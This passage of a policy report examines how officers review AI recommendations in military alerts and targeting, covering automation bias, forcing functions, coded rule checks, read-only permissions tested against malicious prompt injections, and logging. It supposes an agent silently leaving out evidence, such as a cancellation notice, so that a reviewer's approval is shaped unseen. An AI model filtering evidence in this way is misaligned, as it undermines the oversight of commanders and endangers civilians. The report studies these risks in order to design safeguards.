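with explanation: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86 per cent

The explanations have made officers more willing to agree with recommendations, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates is still 40 percentage points, and officers now accept half of the wrong recommendations. A vendor could still truthfully report that explanations improved decisions by 8 percentage points. That average improvement may not be worth having if one of the wrong recommendations officers accept is to fire on an airliner. A study of explanations should therefore report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately.

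### Citations that nobody opens

Citations can make an officer trust a claim even if she never opens them. Five links beside a claim suggest that somebody has checked it, although the software may have attached them automatically and some may not support the claim. Horowitz and Kahn describe an extreme case in which a language model cites an article that doesn't exist and credits it to a real author or journal. Even if the software blocks invented sources, an officer who sees a real document's title may assume that the document supports the claim.

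The closest evidence so far in this report is the comparison of GPT-4o with human assessors, who agreed with its verdicts on citations more often when they could see those verdicts first. The assessors were paying attention to the cited passages because judging them was the whole task. An officer deciding what to do about an aircraft has more reason to leave the citations unread. However, the assessors saw a verdict and not just a link, so the result doesn't measure the effect of unopened citations.

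An experiment could test whether citations help officers reject wrong advice by randomly assigning them to see the same recommendation with no sources, with source titles they can't open, or with working links. This would be fairer than comparing officers who open citations with those who don't, because people probably open links when they are already suspicious and might reject more wrong advice even if the links had no effect. If officers accepted more wrong recommendations with unopenable titles than with no sources, the appearance of evidence would be responsible, because nobody could have read the sources. Working links would then have to help officers catch enough errors to make up for that effect.

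## What a commander needs to review a recommendation properly

Human review is a safeguard only if the reviewer could, in practice, reach a different answer from the software's. Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the Maven system at first but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen. He could see little of why the software had flagged them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), but a log of his shift would still show a human decision for every target.

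### Six conditions for a review that can change the outcome

The reviewer needs time, access to the evidence, the competence to judge it, a real alternative to the recommendation, and the authority to refuse it, and must not be penalized for refusing. If one of these conditions is missing, the others rarely make up for it.

The time a commander needs depends on which checks could change the decision. On the frigate, opening the radar record might take the watch officer ten seconds, a radio call and reply one minute, and a call to civil air traffic control three minutes. She can do all of these before the unidentified aircraft arrives in eight and a half minutes. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, so at this pace they would have had to choose which checks to make.

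The artillery targeter may have had plenty of time, but he lacked the evidence. A reviewer should be able to open the source of each claim and see information the software didn't select, such as her own radar data.

Reviewers need enough expertise to judge the evidence behind a recommendation. An analyst who finds vacuum pumps on a ship's manifest, for example, has to know which pumps can be used to enrich uranium. Reviewers also need to know which tasks the software does well. Probasco and colleagues want developers to restrict language-model tools to a defined set of validated tasks. They worry about demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence and commands drones from one chat window. An officer can't judge how far to trust such a tool's advice unless she knows which of those tasks anyone has tested.

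Suppose the frigate's software proposes three ways to shoot the aircraft down. The officer can reject all three, but then she has no plan and less time to make one. The list should therefore always include a response that keeps her options open, such as a radio call with the frequency and wording ready.

A senior, well-informed reviewer can still lack the authority to act on doubts. During the false alarms of June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to send bomber crews to their aircraft even if he doubted what his screen showed. This requirement remained until the Air Force changed his instructions.

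Penalties for refusing are harder to spot because nobody writes them down. In a headquarters that counts targets per day, a refusal shows up as lost output, while an officer who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software. Accepting can therefore seem safer for her career, even though Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. She may still be legally responsible, as a later section explains. A unit can look for the problem in its own records. If reviewers have refused nothing for a month, either every recommendation was sound or something is discouraging reviewers from checking or refusing.

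### Seventy-two seconds per recommendation

Critics told a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may outrun people's ability to authenticate it, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports. A simple calculation shows how little time a reviewer could have. Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, and the Army's best-known targeting cell had about 20 people. If they shared the work equally:

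1,000 / 20 = 50 recommendations per reviewer per hour

3,600 seconds / 50 = 72 seconds for each

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations an hour, 3 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 70 per cent of the errors. The reviewers would stop 21 of the 30 errors each hour and miss nine, or 108 over a 12-hour shift.

The cell of 20 worked in exercises, and nobody measured it making 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. C4ISRNET quotes a CSET report that calls that rate the "ultimate goal" for the system and its users. The error and catch rates are assumptions for illustration.

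Manson gives lower figures for Maven's capacity, about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. If 20 people working eight hours a day divided the targets among themselves and reviewed each one once, the time per target would fall from 9.6 minutes to just under two. That is more than the 72 seconds they would have at 1,000 recommendations an hour, but in the citation study by Hirsch and colleagues, people took about ten minutes to check one sentence against its source material. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 recommendations an hour would take 167 reviewers.

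Reviewers can be penalised for refusing recommendations even if nobody intends it. Suppose that, in the same example, they also wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the 970 sound recommendations, or about 49 an hour. Together with the 21 errors they stop, that makes 70 refusals an hour, of which 70 per cent are mistakes. A commander who sees only that percentage may tell the reviewers to refuse less, although they are stopping most of the errors.

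### What happens when people have to think first

The best evidence on how to improve a review comes from an experiment on food choices. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", changes to a procedure that make people think at the moment of decision. They recruited 260 American adults through an online marketplace for small jobs and analysed the answers of 199. Each participant saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and named the second highest.

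Some participants worked without advice. Others saw the AI's suggestion and a short explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The remaining participants used one of three forcing designs:

- they made their own choice first, then saw the advice and could change their answer;
- they waited 30 seconds for the advice;
- they saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

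These are the results for picking the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people gave more than three times as many right answers if they were forced to think, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its advice. The three designs for forcing thought did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over making them pause. Adding the confidence figure to the explanation made no significant difference either, which is discouraging for plans to rely on confidence-scored alerts.

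The forcing designs may have made people less accurate when the AI was right. A quarter of the meals came with wrong advice, so the averages in the table imply that people answered correctly about 72 per cent of the time when they saw correct advice immediately, and about 67 per cent with a forcing design. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, and the software is wrong only 3 per cent of the time, a forcing design would cause about 49 wrong decisions in every 1,000 and prevent about six. It would be worth using only where following bad advice is at least eight or nine times as harmful as missing good advice. Firing on an airliner easily meets that threshold, but choosing which report to open first probably does not.

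Users rated the forcing designs as more complex than advice shown immediately (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences were not significant. More worryingly, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An armed force that chooses software by user preference could therefore choose the version most likely to mislead its users.

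Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing gave the most help to people who enjoy hard thinking. When the advice was wrong, that group's success rate at choosing both the ingredient to replace and its best replacement rose from 2 to 11 per cent. The other group's rate rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient to replace.

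Choosing between carbohydrates is very different from responding to an air-defence alert. The participants were not experts, and their main incentive was a three-dollar bonus for the top scorer. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size. A 30-second wait would also take two-fifths of a 72-second review, but only 6 per cent of the time available on the frigate.

### Evidence first, an opponent, planted errors and training

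In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe a wargame they observed at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team of staff officers turned to Donovan, a planning assistant running GPT-4o on a classified network, as soon as the organisers allowed it. Its plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources, and the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that staff should think about a problem before they consult a model. They call their evidence anecdotal, and the wargame had no comparison team that thought first. The West Point experiment doesn't show whether thinking first helps either, because every participant judged the aircraft before seeing advice.

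A milder change is to show the evidence before the recommendation. The officer would see the radar record, the schedule and the cancellation notice, and would see the software's conclusion only if she asked for it. The results on judging first support this change only indirectly, because Buçinca and colleagues always showed the explanation together with the suggestion. The change should add little time if she was going to read the evidence anyway.

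The evidence for having someone argue the opposite is weaker than it can appear. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says an earlier experiment, apparently the one about meals, made users consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of the three forcing designs in the meals experiment asked them to do that. Probasco and colleagues report that a US intelligence research programme called REASON is developing software to challenge analysts' conclusions, but they give no results.

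A model may also miss the same thing as the people it is supposed to challenge. In another War College exercise that month, students drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack and never mentioned Taiwan. The model didn't mention it either, because it wasn't in the scenario or the students' papers. The person running the exercise noticed the omission.

Adding a second reviewer takes time as well as money. If the 20 people in the cell reviewed every recommendation twice, each review would last 36 seconds instead of 72. In the example, one 72-second review catches 70 per cent of errors. Two independent 36-second reviews would match that if each caught 45 per cent (1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70), so the second review helps only if people working twice as fast still catch more than 45 per cent. An opponent required to object to every recommendation would be objecting to sound advice in 97 cases out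 of 100, and the officer would stop listening. It makes more sense to use the opponent only for responses that are hard to undo.

Planted errors would keep reviewers alert and measure how many errors they catch. Airport security does this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In the targeting cell, planting one error per 100 recommendations would produce 100 planted errors in ten hours. If reviewers caught 70, their true catch rate for planted errors would probably be between 61 and 79 per cent. They would probably catch a smaller share of real errors, because invented ones are likely to be easier to spot. The software has to remove every planted error before it can become an order, and nobody should plant a false track on a warship that is handling a real alert.

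Training is the most popular remedy and takes no time during an alert, but the West Point study couldn't show that it explained the cadets' lower error rate. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias. Training may work better if it is specific. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that staff make a model fail in exercises before using it for real planning, so that they see the kinds of mistakes it makes. That seems sensible, though they offer no measurements of its effect.

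### Does the software decide before the human sees anything?

All of these remedies help a person judge what is on the screen. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that with some systems this is too late. The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it, and her subject is the language-model agent, a program that plans its own steps, uses other software to carry them out, and repeats until it judges the goal met. Her argument runs as follows:

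1. The main international proposals on military AI call for human judgement in the kill chain.
2. At a minimum, this means that a person's judgement must be a key part of the explanation for why one target was hit and not another.
3. Merging and analysing the data is often what determines the target.
4. An agent makes the important choices in that work. It decides when to use another sensor or ask a person, what conflicting reports mean, how to divide the commander's order into smaller goals, and how past cases bear on the present one.
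5. The person who approves the result therefore explains very little of it.

One of Davidovic's examples is an agent that proceeds with less confidence because tree shade altered a vehicle's colour in an earlier case. On the frigate, an agent might similarly leave out the cancellation notice because several such notices were wrong last week. The officer would see a clear case for a cargo flight and not know that anything was missing. Davidovic compares this to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but withholds the video that supports an alibi. The prosecutor brings the charge in good faith, unaware that the police officer's selection of evidence determined the outcome.

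The argument is strongest for long lists of targets, where the agent has chosen which buildings the reviewer sees. It is weaker for an alert about an aircraft, because the aircraft appears on the ship's radar whatever the agent does. Human staffs also filter information. A commander in 2003 saw only what a targeting cell of about 2,000 people passed up to him, and few would say he had stopped exercising judgement. But he could question those people, whereas a language model's explanation of why it dropped a report may not be the real reason.

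In the police analogy, the remedy would be to let the prosecutor see the whole file. Davidovic doubts that people can monitor an agent in real time, since it handles far too much data, and expects that any workable monitor would be an AI. That seems right for a system merging hundreds of feeds. An officer reviewing one alert needs much less, perhaps a list of every record that mentions this track or flight, including those the agent set aside. Ordinary software can produce that list without interpreting the records. Davidovic similarly proposes building parts of the agent's control software so that no language model interprets them.

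She limits her claim to a subset of agents, and says there is no public evidence that Lattice, Anduril's battle-management product and her main example, has such an agent at its core. She does not think a ban is realistic, but she wants governments to stop counting a nominal human approval as a safety measure.

Kahn, who defends military AI, agrees that putting a person in front of a machine guarantees nothing. But she argues that armed forces can build teams of people and machines that work well, because they control their users' training, procedures and testing far more tightly than companies do. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth went further, saying that the Army's cell of 20, using Maven, could "match and even exceed" the performance of the 2003 cell.

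In the food experiment, people who received advice from a simulated AI did better overall than people without it, 57 per cent to 42, which supports the case for teams. But the AI was right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have scored higher by accepting all its advice. They often rejected or ignored good advice, and a reviewer who does that makes the results worse. However, accepting all the advice would have scored zero on the meals where the AI was wrong.

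It is much less clear whether such teams do better in war. Whitworth's comparison concerns efficiency, not mistakes. Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The increase doesn't show that the technology caused the harm, and these were early experiments. But the claim that aided teams are more careful needs evidence from operations, which the Somalia record doesn't supply.

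Davidovic's objection looks answerable for a single alert when the officer has time to check a sensor that the agent doesn't control. It looks largely correct for a cell that approves thousands of machine-chosen targets a day.

### Deciding in advance for the most urgent cases

The delay caused by review can also lead to deaths. Suppose the fighter in the earlier example has enough fuel to meet the aircraft approaching the frigate. If it leaves immediately, it meets the aircraft about 19 miles from the ship. Each minute the officer spends deciding moves the meeting point about four miles closer to the ship, and after a delay of roughly four and a half minutes, the fighter arrives too late.

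The trade-off fits into a formula like the earlier one for acting on an alert. Let p again be the probability that the threat is real, C_f the cost of acting on a false alarm and C_m the cost of missing a real threat. Let c be the share of false alarms that a review catches, and d the added chance that a real attack succeeds because of the review, through delay or a mistaken refusal. If the officer would otherwise act at once, reviewing is worthwhile when

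(1 − p) × c × C_f > p × d × C_m

Suppose the software recommends shooting at the unidentified aircraft, with p at 1 per cent, c at 70 per cent, d at 10 per cent and a false alarm as bad as a missed attack. The left side is 0.693 and the right side is 0.001, so she should certainly review the recommendation. In wartime, with a fast, low object heading for the ship, p might be 95 per cent and d 50 per cent, with c still at 70 per cent. The left side is then 0.035 × C_f and the right side is 0.475 × C_m. Review is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least about 14 times as bad as a missed missile, which it isn't if acting means firing an interceptor over an empty sea.

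The usual compromise is to write rules in advance for urgent defence and keep full review for responses that are hard to reverse. ARI, an American AI policy group, proposes a version of this for weapons that fire by themselves, in which Congress would require at least five seconds for a human decision before such a weapon kills. Commanders could waive the requirement, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Five seconds gives a person time to cancel an engagement but hardly any time to check the facts behind it. The exemption would also cover some of the worst known cases, since the battery that destroyed the Tornado was trying to defend itself.

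Writing the rules in advance gives people hours to make the judgement. The rules have to be narrow, because nobody will question them when they apply. The Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile, for example, was too broad. A better rule might apply only inside an area closed to civil aircraft, only to objects faster than any friendly aircraft in the area, and only until the end of the watch. It should run as ordinary code, not as text for a language model to interpret. Such a rule also passes Davidovic's test better than an agent does, because the judgement of whoever wrote it explains the result.

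Reversible responses don't have to wait for a full review. The officer can call the aircraft and send the fighter in the first minute, then use the time gained to decide whether to shoot. A response is less reversible if a foreign crew can see it, because the crew may react to the fighter before anyone recalls it.

Two kinds of case remain difficult. Some responses are both urgent and irreversible, like the Patriot crew's, and for those planners can at best look for another defence, such as decoys, that does less harm if the alarm is false. In a targeting cell, nearly every recommendation is a strike, so reserving full review for irreversible responses saves almost no time. Twenty reviewers who spend ten minutes on each recommendation can handle 120 an hour. The commander has to accept that limit, find more reviewers or accept more errors.

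### A one-page review procedure for an alert

The procedure below combines these findings for the frigate, where the aircraft arrives about eight and a half minutes after the alert. The timings are suggestions, and the evidence supports individual steps but not the procedure as a whole.

| When | What the officer does | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the watch | Confirms the urgent-defence rules, the tasks on which testers have validated the software, and her authority to refuse | The 1980 instructions left the duty officer no choice; Probasco and colleagues' advice on scope |
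| 0:00 | Checks whether an urgent-defence rule applies, and if so acts under it | The formula for when review is worthwhile; the Tornado shows why the rule must be narrow |
| 0:10 | Looks at the radar record and notes her own judgement before opening the recommendation | Buçinca and colleagues: 27% right with forcing designs when the AI was wrong, 8% without (lay people, food task) |
| 0:40 | Orders reversible steps that her judgement supports, such as the radio call | The low threshold for a cheap response; each minute's delay costs the fighter four miles |
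| 1:00 | Opens the recommendation, then the source of the claim that would most change the response if it were false | The Chinese ship, where a look at the original intelligence stopped the boarding |
| 2:00 | Checks something that the software didn't select, such as a neighbouring ship's radar, and the list of records it set aside | Independent sensors exposed the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983; Davidovic's argument about filtering |
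| 3:00 | If the response is hard to reverse, asks a second person for the best reason against it | The War College games, which are anecdotal |
| 3:30 | Reads the live height, course and classification again | The Vincennes crew misread a climbing airliner; the Tornado's label would probably have changed |
| 4:00 | Accepts, amends or refuses, and logs one line of reasons whichever she chooses | The refusal arithmetic: equal paperwork avoids one penalty for refusing (reasoning, not an experiment) |
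| After the watch | Compares decisions with outcomes, counting wrong acceptances and wrong refusals separately | Overall accuracy in the food experiment was 56% and 57%, which hid the difference between 8% and 27% |

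## Limits built into the software

Some safeguards work even if a tired or hurried watch officer skips every step of the review procedure. Ordinary program code applies them before she sees a recommendation or before anyone carries it out. These safeguards reliably stop certain mistakes but have no effect on others.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

The easiest way to limit a language model is to add an instruction such as "never propose a strike on a protected site" to its prompt. The instruction makes forbidden answers less likely but doesn't rule them out.

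Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested how well a model follows such instructions. A language model acted as an airline's customer-service agent, with the airline's rules in its instructions. The booking software carried out any properly formed command, even if it broke the rules. Of GPT-4o mini's failures, 78 per cent left the database wrong without any error message. The researchers then added four short programs, each of which checked the model's commands against one rule before they reached the booking software. The share of tasks done correctly rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. With the newer GPT-5.2, the programs blocked at least one command in 43 of 250 runs. Some of those blocks may have been mistaken, but the checks were still needed with the better model.

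In one task, the customer lied to get a cancellation that the rules forbade. With the checks, the models handled it correctly in all 16 runs, because the relevant check reads the booking record and ignores the conversation. Without the checks, they handled it correctly in at most one run in 16.

Models also comply imperfectly in military tests. In *WARBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.0 per cent for compliance with legal limits, and Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, scored 79.0 per cent. Models that identified more of the limits also complied more. *WARBENCH* concludes from this that most violations happen because the model fails to notice a limit. If so, wording the instruction more firmly won't help much.

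Developers therefore enforce permissions outside the model. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats whatever the model produces as a request. A separate program looks up the relevant facts and lets the request through only if a rule permits it, every requirement is met, no prohibition applies, and the check runs without errors. In a customer-service test, five models executed at least 33 forbidden commands without this program and none with it. The guarantee covers only written rules and assumes that the facts are correct.

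### A fixed list of responses for each kind of alert

Before the frigate sails, staff can write down which responses the software may propose:

| Kind of alert | Responses the software may propose |
|---|---|
| Unidentified aircraft | Call it on the emergency frequency; ask civil air traffic control; send a fighter to look; go to action stations; "nothing here fits" |
| Suspect cargo on a merchant ship | Ask for the original manifest; call the ship; follow it at a distance; refer a boarding to fleet headquarters; "nothing here fits" |
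| Intrusion into the ship's network | Save the logs; cut off one computer; call the cyber duty officer; "nothing here fits" |

The model returns a code for one of these responses, and the display shows the wording staff wrote for that response. The software discards any code that isn't in the row for the current alert, so an invented response never reaches the screen.

Firing is left out of the first row on purpose. Rules written in advance cover attacks that are too fast for review, and in all other cases the officer has to propose firing herself. This keeps any bias the model has towards force from affecting the options, although the model could still describe the aircraft in alarming terms.

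The model can still choose badly within a row of the list, and if the software misclassifies the alert, the officer gets the wrong row. The people who write the list may also include harmful options, and the one in Drinkall's simulations included strikes on refugee camps. The list may not cover events that nobody foresaw, such as a pilot with a failing engine who wants to ditch beside the ship. The right answer is then "Nothing here fits", and the officer has to work out a response without a proposal.

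### Checks against range, no-strike lists and rules of engagement

A permitted response can still be impossible or unlawful in a particular case, so conventional code should check every proposal. Some checks need only simple arithmetic, such as whether a fighter jet has enough fuel. Others compare the proposal with a list of places that forces must not attack.

The American strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows the kind of error that comparing target coordinates with a no-strike list could catch. A gunship crew mistook the hospital, run by Médecins Sans Frontières, for an insurgent-controlled building about 400 metres away, according to CENTCOM (2016), the US command for the region. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off at short notice without the list on board, according to the Press Herald. Headquarters had the list and received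 the target's coordinates, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The crew began firing one minute after sending the coordinates, according to The Washington Times (2015). The firing lasted 29 minutes. A program could have compared the coordinates with the list in under a second. The military now loads the list onto aircraft before take-off.

Suppose the program blocks any aim point whose distance from a protected site is less than the weapon's injury radius plus the possible error in the coordinates. With a radius of 100 metres and a possible error of 50, the limit would be 150 metres, so the program would have blocked a strike on the hospital and allowed one on the building 400 metres away. A more cautious limit of 500 metres would have blocked both strikes, and the troops who had asked for help would not have received any.

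A no-strike check can't protect a place that is mislabeled in the data. It would not have stopped the strike on the girls' school in Minab, because the official target database still listed the building as part of a military base.

The rules can also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system of this kind, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". A faulty rule gives the same wrong answer every time. The Patriot's overly broad definition of an anti-radiation missile was also conventional code. Reddy and colleagues compared each block with the correct solution to the task. All 161 blocks made by their cancellation rule were right, but only two of the 42 made by their baggage rule were. Developers should test each rule separately, including by breaking it deliberately to see whether the tests detect the fault.

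It helps if an officer can see where a rule came from. In *NOMOS* (2026), each coded rule includes the sentence of written policy that it enforces, and the software shows that sentence when the rule blocks a proposal. An officer could then tell whether the policy forbids the proposal or a programmer misread the policy.

Code can't judge hostile intent, so the display should list the rules of engagement that the software couldn't check. Otherwise an officer may assume that "all checks passed" includes those rules.

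Developers must also decide what happens when a check can't run, such as when a database is offline. Reddy and colleagues let the command through, while Sankar and colleagues block it. Blocking is safer for strikes, but troops under fire could then go without support because a file is missing, and radio calls should never have to wait for a database check.

### Recommending without the power to act

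The model on the frigate needs to read the radar track and write to a screen. It doesn't need a password for the radio or for the system that sends orders to aircraft. If it has neither password, a hidden instruction in a web page or a mistake by the model can't launch anything.

Sankar and colleagues also tested this kind of separation. They gave models read-only access to records and then attacked the models with malicious instructions. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time, down from 57.9 per cent. Success at legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent, because many of those tasks required changing records. In telecoms, where few tasks required changes, success stayed at about 75 per cent. A system that only advises is closer to the telecoms case, so its performance should fall little. The main drawback is that the officer has to enter the order herself, though the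 software can fill in the form for her, provided that the order goes out under her login.

Separation is much weaker against attacks whose harm lies in the wording of the answer. In the customer-service and travel tests, these attacks succeeded in 30.2 per cent of protected runs and 41.0 per cent of unprotected ones. This weakness matters for military recommendations because they are text, and any harm they do comes from persuading an officer.

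### Approval levels that rise with irreversibility

The harder a response is to undo, the more approval it should need. The software could search another database without asking anyone. The watch officer could approve making a radio call or sending a fighter, which she can recall. A boarding or a shot outside the urgent-defence rules would need the captain's approval. Waiting for that approval can delay a response. If the captain takes two minutes to reach the console, for example, an approaching aircraft could be 14 miles closer.

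An approval should cover one action. In Sankar and colleagues' design, it applies to the exact command that the person saw, lapses if the relevant facts change, and works once. Approval to send a fighter towards one track couldn't then be used to send it towards another. On a ship, the facts change every second, so the rule has to specify which changes matter, such as a transponder reply or a turn away from the ship.

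Requiring a senior person's approval gives no protection if that person is under the same pressure as everyone else. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that commanders set aside alerts from the targeting platform the military used before the Minab strike. The alerts warned that some target data were years old and needed rechecking. Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian account of the same report, adds that a flagged target needed a senior officer's approval before it could be added to the target list. Two of CNN's unnamed sources gave speed as the reason for going ahead.

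If the sources are right, the platform had both a warning and a higher approval level, and the target passed both. A block that clears only when somebody attaches a recent picture would have been harder to clear without checking the target, because it requires new evidence instead of another signature. It would also have delayed strikes, since analysts hadn't managed to update all the records before the war began.

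### Withholding a recommendation without sources

The software can withhold a recommendation if any claim that would change the response lacks a source. This check would catch a cargo flight that the model invented, but not a false schedule or a real manifest that the model misread.

The more often the automatic checker rejects good claims, the more sound recommendations the software will withhold. If each recommendation rests on three well-supported claims and the checker wrongly rejects one claim in ten, the software would withhold about 27 per cent of them (1 − 0.9³). As with any abstention, the officer should still see the alert and the documents that the search found, with a note identifying the claim that failed.

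### When the model is unavailable or withdrawn

The software can become unavailable if a ship loses its data link, an update breaks it, or the supplier stops providing it. The blog post *PENTAGON-ANTHROPIC CLASH REACHES INFLECTION POINT* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which the defence secretary was to tell Anthropic to accept "all lawful use" of Claude or be designated a supply-chain risk. The department took until October to stop using the company's products, whereas a watch officer whose screen goes blank has only minutes to respond.

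The simplest fallback uses the parts of the software that work without a language model. If the model does not answer within, say, 20 seconds, the software shows the track, the search results and the permitted responses that pass the coded checks, in an order that staff fixed beforehand. The officer loses only the written assessment. If the whole system fails, she needs the same list of responses on paper.

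Drinkall argues that choosing a model means choosing a level of legal and moral risk, because models given the same simulated war struck civilian targets at different rates. Switching to another company's model is therefore risky. The replacement needs its own tests before it goes into service, and the software shouldn't switch models without notice.

People also have to stay able to work without the model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that repeatedly deferring to the model's recommendations may erode that ability. Regular watches with the model switched off would preserve some of it, though work on those watches would be slower. Even with practice, a targeting cell of 20 people could not do by hand what took 2,000 in 2003, so its fallback has to include striking fewer targets.

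### Does this remove the point of a language model?

A developer could object that these limits reduce a flexible tool to a lookup table. Armed forces want language models partly because the models can deal with a strange message or a situation that no manual describes. If the model may only pick one of five responses, a much cheaper program might be enough.

Probasco and colleagues reply that flexibility is a hazard when nobody has tested it, so they want developers to limit these tools to validated tasks. Each added task requires more testing. By the rule of thumb in an earlier section, showing that the fault rate on one task is probably below 1 per cent takes about 300 tests without a fault. Five tasks would need 1,500 and fifty would need 15,000. Developers can't draw up a complete list of tasks to test for an assistant that will attempt anything.

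The case for limits is convincing for alerts, where a mistake can kill people within minutes, but the limits needn't apply to everything the model does. It can still read a garbled message in any language, explain a conflict between two reports, or suggest an innocent reason for a missing transponder reply. If it proposes something that isn't on the list of permitted responses, the software can save the proposal for staff to consider after the watch. A headquarters planning over several days can allow the model much more freedom, since people have time to examine an unusual proposal.

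The objection is strongest when circumstances change quickly. A list written for peacetime may be wrong on the first day of a war, and a slow approval process would delay the correction. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to adjust or end the use of these systems as conditions change, much as they already change rules of engagement. Each new list would need a quick test and a way to restore the old one.

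### The record of a decision

The inquiry into the Kunduz strike interviewed more than 65 witnesses and collected over 3,000 pages of evidence. After Minab, Senator Kaine asked in *letter to secdef on minab strikes* (2026) why the school had stayed on the target list for years. Good records wouldn't replace interviews, but they could show within minutes what was on a screen and who approved it.

The software should write nearly all of the record automatically, leaving the officer to add a line of reasons. Here is a completed example for the invented alert on the frigate:

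| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Alert | 02:14:00. Track 4471, unidentified aircraft, 60 nautical miles, 420 knots, descending towards ship, no transponder reply |
| Versions | Model 3.2; rule file 118; response list "unidentified aircraft", version 9 |
| Passages retrieved | Airline schedule, line 212; cancellation notice of 23:40; corridor map; standing orders, paragraph 14. Not reached: airfield intelligence database |
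| Recommendation (exact text) | "1. Call on emergency frequency. 2. Send fighter with tanker to identify. Probably civilian, 60 per cent. Scheduled flight cancelled; no other match found." |
| Rule checks | Radio call: passed. Fighter alone: blocked, 90 kg short of fuel. Fighter with tanker: passed. Hostile intent: software cannot check |
| Reviewer's first view | 02:14:30. "Looks civil. Call it." |
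| What the reviewer opened | Radar record, 02:14:10; recommendation, 02:15:00; cancellation notice, 02:15:20. Not opened: schedule, map, standing orders |
| Decisions and approval | 02:14:40, radio call. 02:16:00, fighter with tanker. Both approved by the watch officer |
| Time taken | 40 seconds to the first decision; 2 minutes to the second |
| Reasons | "Flight cancelled and no answer to two calls. Fighter can be recalled." |
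| Outcome (added later) | 02:18:30, pilot answered. Cargo aircraft under a new flight number, transponder fault. Fighter recalled |

An investigator needs the versions to tell which rules applied that night. The list of unopened documents shows what the officer could have read but didn't, although opening a document doesn't prove that she read it. In this case, the outcome also shows that the search found the cancelled flight but missed its replacement.

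Rosen and Anderson-Samways would add the model's written reasoning and the name of the person accountable for each engagement. The reasoning is worth keeping as evidence of what the model produced, though it may not explain why.

Officers may write defensively if they expect every line to be used against them, and records this detailed would be valuable to an enemy. The force therefore has to decide in advance who may read them and for what purpose. It should also keep the records of uneventful nights, because an investigator who sees only the records of disasters can't tell whether skipping the standing orders was unusual.

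## Testing the system together with its users

A benchmark tests a language model by itself, on a fixed set of questions with known answers. In a command post, the model is used with a search program, a display and an officer who has little time, so a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good decisions. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, people who saw the simulated AI's advice were right less often than the AI.

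The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) therefore divides testing into four layers in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). Testers examine the model, which is all a benchmark covers, then the model inside the larger software, then how people work with it, and finally the whole arrangement on realistic missions against a realistic enemy.

### The officer, the model and both together

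In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies for a system to test AI models from any vendor. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that DIU wanted to know "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Comparing the team with the officer alone shows whether the software helps her, while a comparison with the model alone shows whether her review improves on its recommendation.

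The Brazilian Air Force pilot study described earlier did not test analysts working with the assistant. Dantas and colleagues plan to add this condition by having the same analysts repeat a reconnaissance report with the assistant's help. They will need a new picture of equal difficulty, because analysts who have already written the report once would probably do better the second time even without help.

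A test also has to include wrong advice. If the model is right in 97 cases out of 100, an officer who accepts everything will score 97 per cent, and that score won't show how she responds when the model is wrong.

### A test for the frigate's software

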